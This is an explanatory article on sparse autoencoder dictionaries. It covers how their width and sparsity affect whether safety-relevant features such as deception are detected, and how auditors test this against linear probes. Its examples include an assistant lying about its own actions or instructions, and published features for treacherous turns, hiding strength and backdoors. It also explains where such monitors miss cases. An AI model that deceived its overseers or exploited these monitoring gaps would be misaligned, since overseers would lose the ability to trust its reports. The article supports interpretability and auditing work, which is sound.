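# Whether sparse dictionaries still detect safety-relevant concepts when their width and sparsity change

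## Sparse dictionaries, and what width and sparsity control

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long list called a dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, broke the activity of a one-layer model's 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and some of the features they found appeared to stand for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content.

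Safety auditors are interested in SAEs for that reason. But training a dictionary requires choosing how many features it will have (its width) and roughly how many of them may be active at once (its sparsity), and different choices produce different features. A concept that one dictionary captures reliably with a single feature may have a feature in another dictionary that detects only some instances of it, or may have no feature there at all.

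### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 768 activations per token at each layer. Most work on larger models trains dictionaries on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its output to and all later layers read from.

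Most numbers in an activation don't track just one concept. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so the concept's presence adds a certain vector to the activation. According to the superposition hypothesis, there are more of these directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap.

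*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why concepts can usually be told apart even when their representations overlap. In the example, two concepts share a single number. The first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. If only one concept is present, the sign shows which. If both are present, the number is 0, exactly as if neither were. When each concept occurs independently on one token in a hundred, this collision happens on only one token in ten thousand, so two concepts fit in the space of one with few errors. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other do the same for three concepts in a plane, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. All of this depends on concepts being rare, because collisions would be constant if many were present at once.

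Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small artificial networks learn such arrangements in training, though they found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The hypothesis remains an approximation. Shi and colleagues also review evidence that, in trained language models, some quantities vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions. Such a concept may have no single feature that represents it, whatever the dictionary's width.

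### Rebuilding an activation from three features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

f = σ(Ex + b)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = Df + c

Each row of the matrix E acts as a detector for one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets most strengths to zero, and a feature fires, or is active, on a token when its strength there is above zero. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small over billions of tokens:

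loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on using many features, weighted by the coefficient λ. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model names the features by reading texts on which they fire.

Suppose activations have four dimensions, the dictionary has eight features, and on some token x = (3.0, 1.2, 0.1, 0.4). Five features have strength zero and the offset c is zero. The other three, with invented names, are these:

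| Feature | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Legal language | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.5 | (0.9, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| Deception | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Rebuilt activation | | | (2.9, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4) |

The rebuilt activation is off by 0.1 in the first dimension and 0.2 in the third, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the penalty is λ times the number of active features, the loss with all three features at λ = 0.01 is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Switching off the deception feature would raise the error to 0.18 and the loss to 0.20, so keeping it gives the lower loss. At λ = 0.2, switching it off lowers the loss from 0.65 to 0.58. If activations like this one were typical, training with the heavier penalty would tend to turn the deception feature off for them, even though the text and the model had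 not changed.

### Width, alive features and dead features

Width is the number of features in the dictionary, or equivalently the number of rows in E. The trainer sets it before training starts, in the same way for every type of SAE. Some features stop firing during training and never recover, so the dictionary can end up with far fewer working features than its width. Features that never fire on a large sample of text are called dead, and the rest are called alive.

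Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and found that 2%, 35% and 65% of the features, respectively, were dead on a sample of ten million tokens. A 32-fold increase in width therefore produced only about an 11-fold increase in live features, to roughly 12 million. The share of dead features depends heavily on how the dictionary is trained. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that up to 90% of features died when they took no preventive measures. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7% of features were dead in their largest dictionary, a 16-million-feature one trained on OpenAI's GPT-4.

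An audit report that gives a dictionary's width should therefore also give the number of alive features and describe the sample used to count them, because whether a feature counts as dead depends on the sample. A feature that fires on one token in a hundred million will most likely look dead on ten million tokens, and some concepts an auditor cares about may well be that rare in ordinary text.

### Three ways of setting the sparsity

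The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. The main types of SAE differ mostly in the function σ and in how the trainer reaches a target L0.

The earliest dictionaries for language models use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the feature strengths. The trainer chooses λ and learns the resulting L0 only after training. Templeton and colleagues used this design and ended up with fewer than 300 active features per token. Because the L1 penalty increases with the strength of active features as well as their number, training shrinks every strength below the value that would rebuild the activation best.

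For each token, the encoder in a TopK dictionary keeps the k largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k without a sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues, who brought this older design to large language models, acknowledge that forcing the same count on every token is probably not ideal. Whether a feature fires also depends on how strong the other features are. With k = 64, a feature that ranks 65th on one token is set to zero, even though the same strength would have made it fire on a token with fewer strong features. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. Matryoshka dictionaries also require the first portion of the features to rebuild the activation on their own, which makes it harder for a specific feature to take over cases from a general one.

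Each feature in a JumpReLU dictionary has its own learned threshold θ. A raw score below θ becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design because a detector often gives a small positive score when its concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets those false alarms through, and lowering the offset b to suppress them also weakens the true firings. The JumpReLU penalty is λ times the number of active features, as in the worked example.

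Their derivation also shows that training stops moving a threshold θ when two effects of raising it slightly are equal: the sparsity penalty falls by λ for each firing removed, and the reconstruction loses what those firings contributed. The weakest surviving firings therefore improve the reconstruction by about λ on average, regardless of whether they mark a lie or a comma.

It is also possible to train a JumpReLU dictionary toward a particular L0. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty on the plain count of active features with one that grows with the square of the count's distance from a target. The release covers Google's Gemma 3 models and succeeds *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a similar suite for Gemma 2. The earlier suite has more than 2,000 dictionaries, with several sparsities for each model, layer and width.

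### Why neither setting has a correct value

Choosing the dictionary that rebuilds activations best is not a reliable way to set either width or sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues found that, other things equal, a wider dictionary rebuilds activations better at any given sparsity, so choosing this way would always favor a wider one. An infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could hold a separate feature for every activation that ever occurs and rebuild each of them perfectly, but it would explain nothing, because it would amount to a list of the activations. Gao and colleagues give this case as a reason not to trust reconstruction alone, as does *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of eight tests for comparing dictionaries.

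Trainers also can't set the width by counting the model's concepts, because nobody knows how many there are. Shi and colleagues stress that the trainer chooses the width, which is separate from the unknown number of features in the model. A wider dictionary may use its extra room for new concepts, or it may replace one feature with several more specific ones (feature splitting).

Allowing more active features (a higher L0) also lowers the reconstruction error, and reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, on a scale where 1 is the error of always guessing the average activation. The formula gives an error of about 0.51 for 16,384 features with 32 active. Making the dictionary eight times wider lowers the error to 0.42, while allowing eight times as many active features instead lowers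 it to 0.39. Two very different dictionaries can therefore have nearly the same error.

Other measures of quality do not agree with each other either. In the same experiments on GPT-2 small, a higher L0 made features harder to explain by simple word patterns but better at matching known concepts, until at 512 active features, close to the model's 768 dimensions, the matching got worse as well. Karvonen and colleagues report more generally that gains on the usual scores do not reliably carry over to practical tasks. There have been attempts to find the right L0 by other means. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) puts it at around 200 to 250 for the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B and notes that most openly available dictionaries sit below 100. The dictionaries in use spread widely:

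| Dictionaries | Model | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 16,000 to 1 million | several per width |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | 4,000 to 65,000 | 20 to 1,000 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |

### What an auditor needs from a dictionary

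Auditors want dictionaries for two jobs. One is to monitor a concern they have already named, for instance by raising an alarm whenever a deception feature fires. The other is to find a concern nobody had named, by looking through the features that fire while the model behaves oddly. Google DeepMind (2025) offered Gemma Scope 2 for similar uses, such as auditing AI agents and studying jailbreaks and sycophancy.

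A linear probe is a simpler alternative for the first job. The auditor collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on them, and fits a weight for each dimension of the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. This requires labels but no dictionary. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons in which simple methods of this sort detected named concepts better than SAEs did. It suggests that this is because an SAE only approximates the activation and so loses some of the information a classifier could use. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the concept, but not that the model uses it, and a concept can be present even if a probe fails to detect it. In the case of two concepts sharing one number, for example, no linear readout can recover more than half of either concept's variance, however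 rare the concepts are.

A probe cannot suggest what to look for, though, and Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are worth using because they can. In one of their examples, which is close to an audit, researchers used SAE features to find which properties of a response predict human approval in data for training chatbots. One finding was that toxic responses had high win rates.

For either job, it matters whether a feature fails in precision or in recall. Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. Features are commonly named by reading the texts that activate them most strongly, which gives evidence only about precision because it leaves out texts where the feature should have fired but didn't. Templeton and colleagues set out to establish that the concept is present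 when each of their example features fires and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, neither of which measures recall. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words beginning with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features have absorbed those cases. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested for such gaps by generating new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Many features with a clear interpretation often failed to fire on the new texts, and average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider.

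A monitor that relies on a feature raises no alarm when the feature misses an occurrence of the concept. Peng and colleagues think such gaps matter less for discovery, because once a feature has suggested a concept, the auditor can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. This argument holds only if the feature fired somewhere in the material the auditor examined. If an audit covers a few dozen transcripts and the relevant feature fires on none of them, the concept never gets onto the list of things to check.

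## Setting up a test of one concept across several dictionaries

An auditor who knows which concept to look for can measure how well a dictionary detects it, and whether a different width or sparsity would change the result. The test needs labelled texts, several dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, and a linear probe as a baseline. The auditor usually has to train only the probe, because several groups have published dictionaries in a range of widths and sparsities.

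### Defining the concept and collecting texts

"Deception" is too vague to test. The word covers a lie told to a user, a misleading omission and a con man in a novel, and a feature could detect any one of these without the others. The auditor needs a rule that two people would apply in nearly the same way. For example, a text might count as deceptive if the assistant tells the user something that the conversation shows to be false. This rule would include an assistant that claims to have sent an email when the log shows that it didn't, but not one that gets a date wrong.

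It helps to list the main subtypes of the concept before looking at any features. If the concept is lying, for example, an assistant might lie about a product, its own actions or its instructions. A feature could detect most lies of the first two kinds but miss nearly every lie about instructions, and only separate counts for each subtype would reveal the gap.

The negative texts should include ordinary conversations, which show how often a feature would raise false alarms in normal use. They should also include hard negatives, which resemble the positives but lack the concept, such as an assistant admitting that it never sent the email, or accurately summarising a fraud trial. Without them, a feature for emails or for fraud could pass as a deception feature. The positives and negatives should also match in length, format and source, since a feature could separate them by any consistent difference.

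Accidental differences between sentences that contain a concept and those that don't do affect the results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested dictionaries on 113 labelled datasets, one of which asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Among the eight features that best separated the two groups of sentences, one had a label about living rooms and another had one about materials for scientific experiments. On test sentences in a different language, a classifier that used only the feature with the most relevant label did slightly better than one that used all eight.

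The number of texts limits how finely the auditor can compare dictionaries. With 200 positive texts, a measured recall of 88% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With only 40 examples of a subtype, a measured recall of 50% is compatible with a true recall of about 35% to 65%. Finding candidate features takes relatively little data. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) looked for toxicity features using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts per language, and a tenth of that data gave about 99% of the performance.

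### Choosing the dictionaries

The dictionaries should differ only in width and sparsity, and share their type and training data as far as possible. The smallest useful grid has four dictionaries, a narrow and a wide one at a low L0 and the same two widths at a high L0. If an auditor compares only a narrow dictionary at L0 50 with a wide one at L0 100, they can't tell which setting made the difference.

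Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone comparing SAE designs to test several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many of their scores change with sparsity. The same advice applies to an audit, since a feature that looks unreliable at one L0 may work at another.

Published L0 values are averages over text like the training text, so the auditor should measure L0 again on the audit's own texts. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with an L0 of 50 on passages of 1,024 tokens and found that L0 rose to 55 on documents of 8,192 tokens. This shift is small, but conversations with tools and long logs may differ more from ordinary training text than these documents did.

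### Finding candidate features

The auditor runs the model on every text, passes the activations through each dictionary's encoder and records the feature strengths. A text has many tokens, so the auditor then reduces each feature's strengths to one number per text. *Qwen-Scope* uses the highest strength on any token, and counts the feature as firing if that number is above zero. Kantamneni and colleagues use only the strength on the last token.

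Taking the maximum suits a concept that appears in a single phrase, but it makes false alarms more likely in long texts. A feature that fires by mistake on one token in 1,000 would fire at least once in about 39% of 500-token texts, if its mistakes were independent. Reading only the last token avoids this problem, but it misses a feature that fires on the lie but not after it.

The auditor then ranks the features by how differently they behave on positive and negative texts. Karvonen and colleagues, like Kantamneni and colleagues, compare average strengths, whereas the Qwen researchers compare how often each feature fires. The two rankings can differ. A feature that fires with strength 40 on a tenth of the positives has an average strength of 4, and one that fires with strength 3 on nine tenths of them has an average of 2.7. If neither fires on the negatives, ranking by average strength puts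 the rarer feature first, although the other would make a far better monitor. The auditor can take the top few features from both rankings with little extra work.

The texts used to rank features cannot also be used for the final scores. In a dictionary with 256,000 features, some will separate a few hundred texts partly by luck. The same problem arises when choosing among dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that picking the best of many SAE classifiers by its test score could make SAEs appear to beat simpler methods when they don't. They therefore choose the classifier on validation data and report its score on separate test data.

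### Scoring the candidates

A feature that fires on 176 of 200 positive texts and 9 of 200 negative ones has a recall of 176/200, or 88%, and a precision of 176/185, or 95%.

Precision depends on how common the concept is, so a test set that is half positive gives a much higher figure than real use would. If one conversation in 1,000 were deceptive, then in 100,000 conversations this feature would fire on 88 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 4,500 of the others, a precision of about 2%. An audit should therefore also report the share of negatives on which the feature fires (here 4.5%), separately for ordinary and hard negatives.

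Recall and precision, as calculated here, treat any strength above zero as a detection. AUROC uses the strengths themselves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Sparse features produce many ties, because their strength on most texts is exactly zero. If a feature fires on a share r of the positives and on no negatives, it ranks the positive text higher with probability r and ties the rest of the time:

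AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

A feature that never gives a false alarm but catches only 39% of the positives has an AUROC of about 0.70. A feature that fires on most positives and also on many negatives could get the same score, so AUROC cannot replace recall and precision. Lowering the alarm threshold won't help the first feature catch more positives, because its activation strength is zero on the texts it misses.

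Some concepts take more than one feature to detect. A k-sparse probe is a classifier that takes the k highest-ranked features and learns a weight for each from the labelled texts. Karvonen and colleagues use k = 1, 2 and 5, and Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use 16 and 128. A small k tests whether the concept has a few features of its own. A good score at k = 128 shows that the dictionary has kept the information, but a person looking through the features might not recognise any as being about deception.

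A simpler option is the union of several features, which counts a text as positive if any of them fires. It has no weights to learn, and the auditor can trace each alarm to a particular feature and token. The Qwen researchers built their toxicity detector this way and found that, for English, using more than a very small number of features helped little. Adding a feature cannot lower recall, but it can add false alarms, so the auditor should decide how many to include before looking at the test texts.

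### The linear probe as a control

A low score could mean that the dictionary is poor or that the model's activations at that layer don't contain the concept. To tell these apart, the auditor trains a linear probe on the activations themselves, using the same texts and tokens. If the probe detects the concept but the dictionary doesn't, the activations contain the information and the dictionary has lost it.

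A dictionary can "lose" a concept in two ways. It may leave the information out of its reconstruction, or it may spread the information over so many features that no small group captures it. Training another probe on the rebuilt activation x̂ separates these cases. If this probe succeeds, some weighted combination of the features still carries the information. If it fails while the probe on the original activation succeeds, the information is in the reconstruction error.

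There is good evidence that probes are a demanding comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE classifiers to a set of ordinary methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task. This procedure selected an SAE on 14 of 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Mistakes in the labels probably don't fully explain the gap, because it also appears in artificial data where the true concepts are known exactly. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best type of dictionary. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

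Probe scores can also be misleading. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 activation dimensions can separate almost any 400 training texts, however they are labeled, so only its score on new texts counts. Hard negatives matter as much for the probe as for the features. If a probe does clearly worse than a single feature, it probably had too few training texts or was fit poorly, because a ReLU or JumpReLU feature is itself a linear score with a cut-off on any one token, and a well-trained probe should be able to match it.

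### Matching features between dictionaries

Features in different dictionaries have unrelated index numbers, so the auditor needs another way to tell whether a feature in one corresponds to a feature in another. If both dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model, their features are directions in the same space. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(d₁, d₂) = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

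Cosine similarity equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. He, Shu and colleagues note that there is no principled threshold for calling two features neighbours. They calculate that among F random directions in D dimensions, any two are very unlikely to have a cosine above √(12 ln F / D). This bound is 0.174 for their dictionaries with 32,000 features and 0.186 for those with 128,000. When they generated random directions, the largest cosines were 0.09 and 0.10.

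A cosine of 0.3 is therefore well above chance, but it doesn't show that two features detect the same thing. In the earlier four-dimensional example of reconstruction, the features for French text and legal language have a cosine of 0.6. He, Shu and colleagues also found a Brexit feature in a wide dictionary, and its closest counterpart in the narrower ones was a general feature for historical movements. An auditor who relied on the cosine alone might mistake one for the other. The labelled texts provide a second check, because two features that detect the same concept should also fire on mostly the same positives.

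### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an auditor uses one set of texts to choose features and train the probe, then tests the deception rule on a separate set of 200 positive and 200 negative texts. The positives are 80 lies about products, 80 about the assistant's actions and 40 about its instructions. In a dictionary with 16,000 features, the best feature fires on 180 positives and 10 negatives. The auditor then repeats the test on a dictionary with 256,000 features and the same L0.

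The table shows five possible outcomes, using invented figures. Each cell gives the number of positives flagged, then the number of negatives flagged, out of 200 each. The probe doesn't use the dictionary, so its result is the same in the first four rows. The last row shows what the auditor might have found by running the whole test at an earlier layer.

| Result in the wider dictionary | Best feature | Union of three features | Linear probe |
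|---|---|---|---|
| The feature persists | 176 / 9 | 184 / 16 | 190 / 8 |
| The feature splits | 78 / 3 | 182 / 11 | 190 / 8 |
| The features miss a subtype | 152 / 8 | 156 / 12 | 190 / 8 |
| No feature works | 44 / 30 | 80 / 62 | 190 / 8 |
| The probe fails too | 40 / 32 | 78 / 66 | 108 / 96 |

If the feature persists, its recall falls from 90% to 88%, which is well within the margin of error. The auditor then has evidence that this change in width doesn't matter for this concept, though a change in L0 still might.

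If the concept splits across three features, the best one is as precise as before but has a recall of only 39%. The union of the three has a recall of 91%, because each covers a different part of the concept. A monitor that used only the best feature would miss 122 of the 200 lies, even though the dictionary as a whole detects deception about as well as the narrow one.

Where the features miss a subtype, the union catches 153 of the 160 lies about products and actions but only 3 of the 40 about instructions. Its overall recall is 78%, which looks like a modest general decline, so the auditor needs to count by subtype to see the gap. If the probe catches 36 of the 40 lies about instructions, the model's activations do distinguish them, and the auditor could look for another feature that covers them or use the probe for that subtype.

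When the probe detects deception but no feature does, the auditor can report only that the search found no usable feature in this dictionary, not that the model has no representation of deception at this layer. The next step would be to try a dictionary with another width or L0, or simply to use the probe as the monitor.

The probe may also fail, for example by flagging 54% of positives and 48% of negatives, which is close to guessing. The auditor then can't blame the dictionary for missing the concept, because the probe didn't find it in the activations either. The model may represent the concept at another layer or in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or the labels may be inconsistent. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so the auditor would have to check the labels and try other layers before drawing any conclusion about the model.

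### Why a feature's label cannot replace the test

Collecting 400 texts takes much longer than searching a public website for features labelled "deception", but such labels usually describe only a feature's strongest activations, and a monitor also has to handle the weak ones.

The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues from Anthropic's graphs that the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fits only very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total. It also argues that a typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. A higher threshold would exclude weak activations, but the post notes that it would also make a monitor miss real cases.

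Labels can also be wrong about what makes a feature fire strongly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose label on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, refers to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. The methods researchers use to check labels also have problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studied labels written from each feature's ten most strongly activating sentences and found that choices made in setting up the labelling process account for most of the variation in label scores.

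A feature can have a high label score and still have poor recall. In the usual scoring method, which Karvonen and colleagues follow, a language model reads a new set of passages, some that activate the feature and some random, and uses the label to predict which ones activate it. Random text rarely contains the concept, so the test includes few passages where the feature misses it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested for such misses directly in a Gemma 2 dictionary with a million features. Among 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts written to resemble their activating examples, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

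Those 82 features are only 6% of the total, so most well-labelled features passed. This gives limited reassurance for an audit, partly because the researchers had to exclude about four fifths of the features they sampled. Many of these fired too rarely to test, and features for safety concepts may well fire rarely too. The new texts also imitated each feature's own examples rather than a concept defined beforehand, so a feature that fires on every text about phishing emails and on no other kind of deception would have perfect sensitivity but low recall for deception.

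Comparing labels between dictionaries is an even weaker test. The forum post compares 22 safety-related features from Anthropic's list for its 1-million-feature dictionary with the list for its 34-million-feature dictionary. Only 7 seemed to have a counterpart. A commenter replied that the published lists were probably not exhaustive and was 80% confident that a full search would find counterparts for at least some of the others. The tally is therefore weak evidence about whether the features persisted, because a feature missing from the list may still be in the dictionary. Running the same labelled texts through both dictionaries would have settled the question, but Anthropic had not released the dictionaries.

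### Public suites of dictionaries

Open models are easier to test, though not every public suite lets an auditor vary both settings. Gemma Scope has the most detailed range of widths. For one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Lieberum and colleagues repeatedly doubled the width from 16,000 to 524,000 features, using the same set of sparsity penalties at each width, and also trained dictionaries with a million features. Equal penalties don't guarantee equal L0, so the auditor should pair these dictionaries by their measured L0. Most other layers have dictionaries of only one or two widths.

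Gemma Scope 2 has a more regular grid, with four widths and three L0 targets at four layers of each Gemma 3 model. McDougall and colleagues also provide versions adapted to the chat models, which auditors usually want to examine. In *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the page for one of these chat models, Google recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. These settings are a sensible starting point, but they don't guarantee that a particular concept has a reliable feature.

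Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries for SAEBench that cover seven types of SAE, three widths and six sparsities, so an auditor can also use them to test whether a result depends on the type of SAE. These dictionaries cover only one layer in each of two fairly small models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, they trained exactly the four-dictionary grid described above. They promised to release the weights "in the coming months", so an auditor would need to check that the weights are available.

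The other two suites are less suitable. Llama Scope has two widths but only one L0, while Qwen-Scope has two L0 values but only one width for most models. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, change both settings at once, with an L0 of 50 for the narrow dictionaries and 100 for the wide ones.

| Dictionaries | Model and layers | Widths | L0 | Settings that can vary separately |
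|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, one layer each | 16,000 to 524,000, plus 1 million | several per width | both |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes, four layers each | 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 | both |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, one layer each | 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | six values, about 20 to 640 | both |
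| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B chat model, every layer | 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 and 160 | both |
| He, Shu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, every layer | 32,000 and 128,000 | 50 | width |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Five standard Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, every layer | one per model, 32,000 to 80,000 | 50 and 100 | sparsity |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Two mixture-of-experts models, every layer | 32,000 and 128,000 | 50 and 100, respectively | neither |

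## Choosing the width: when a rare concept gets its own feature

Testing every published width for every concept would take a long time, so an auditor would like to know in advance how wide a dictionary has to be. The most direct evidence comes from a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries (1 million, 4 million and 34 million features) on activations from halfway through the model and checked which of several hundred known concepts had a feature in each. Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, and whether a dictionary covered a concept depended closely on how often the concept occurred in the training text.

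### How the researchers tested coverage

For each concept, the researchers gave Claude a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token. Claude then wrote explanations of the five strongest features. A human rater checked whether any explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responded to. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, but one about mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would barely pass.

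The main comparison covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The researchers chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, so they could estimate a concept's frequency by counting the word in text similar to the training data. Some errors remained, such as counting the verb "lead" as the element.

This test is much easier to pass than a test of recall. A concept counts as covered if a suitable feature fires once on a prompt that names the concept, even if the feature misses half of the concept's other occurrences. The test can also miss a concept that the dictionary does cover, because it overlooks a suitable feature that ranks sixth. A pass shows that the dictionary has a candidate feature, which an auditor would still have to try on labelled texts.

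### The frequency rule

Concepts that the training text mentions often almost always had a feature, and those it mentions rarely or never did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive features:

threshold frequency ≈ 1 / (number of alive features)

Frequency here means occurrences per token. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the results for the three dictionaries fell roughly on a single S-shaped curve. The threshold was also similar for all four categories.

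Suppose a concept occurs once per 5 million tokens. The table compares it with the threshold in each dictionary, ignoring the "slightly below".

| Dictionary | Dead | Alive features | Threshold | The concept is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens | 4.9 times too rare |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens | 1.8 times too rare |
| 34M | 65% | 11.7 million | once per 11.7 million tokens | 2.3 times more common than needed |

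The rule therefore predicts that the concept will have no feature of its own in the 1M or 4M dictionary but probably will in the 34M dictionary. The 4M case is fairly close, since the curve gives a probability rather than a sharp cut-off. An auditor who used the full width instead of the number of alive features would wrongly predict a feature in the 4M dictionary, or come close to predicting one, because 4.2 million features would put the concept almost at the threshold.

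The number of alive features in the 34M dictionary is uncertain because the researchers sampled only 10 million tokens. A working feature that fires at random, on average once per 12 million tokens, has a 43% chance of never firing in that sample and being counted as dead.

Applying the rule to rarer concepts quickly increases the computation needed for training. That computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation would then grow with the square of the width, so reaching concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times as much. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would need around a billion alive features, about 85 times as many as the 34M dictionary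 has. The researchers think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet. They estimate that finding all of them, at every layer, would take much more computation than training the model did.

### Earthquakes and London boroughs

Two examples from the study show what a missing feature looks like in practice. While examining features with directions close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the researchers found a group of earthquake features in the 4M and 34M dictionaries. The 1M dictionary had nothing similar in that neighbourhood, and even its nearest features seemed unrelated. (The San Francisco feature was different: the 1M dictionary had one, which split into several in the wider dictionaries.)

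Rarity may not fully explain the earthquake gap. Earthquakes are a fairly common topic, and under the frequency rule, anything mentioned more than once per million tokens should probably have a feature even in the 1M dictionary. The features in the wider dictionaries may represent something narrower than earthquakes in general, or earthquakes may be an exception, since the rule only gives probabilities. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that a common concept has a feature without checking.

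The London boroughs are a clearer case, because the researchers tested the model's knowledge separately. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know a concept, whether that concept is a borough or a nerve agent.

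### Which dictionary each safety feature came from

Most of the safety features that made the study well known come from either the narrowest or the widest dictionary:

| Dictionary | Published features |
|---|---|
| 1M | secrecy, sycophantic praise, internal conflict, openness and honesty, security vulnerabilities in code |
| 34M | treacherous turns, biding time and hiding strength, influence and manipulation, backdoors in code, scam emails, biological weapons |

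The list doesn't show that a dictionary needs tens of millions of features to represent a treacherous turn, where someone cooperates until it is safe to stop. The researchers mostly found these features by writing prompts about a topic and looking at which features fired, and they don't report searching for each concept at all three widths. None of the safety features they list comes from the 4M dictionary, but it would be very strange if that dictionary had no features for deception or weapons when a narrower one did.

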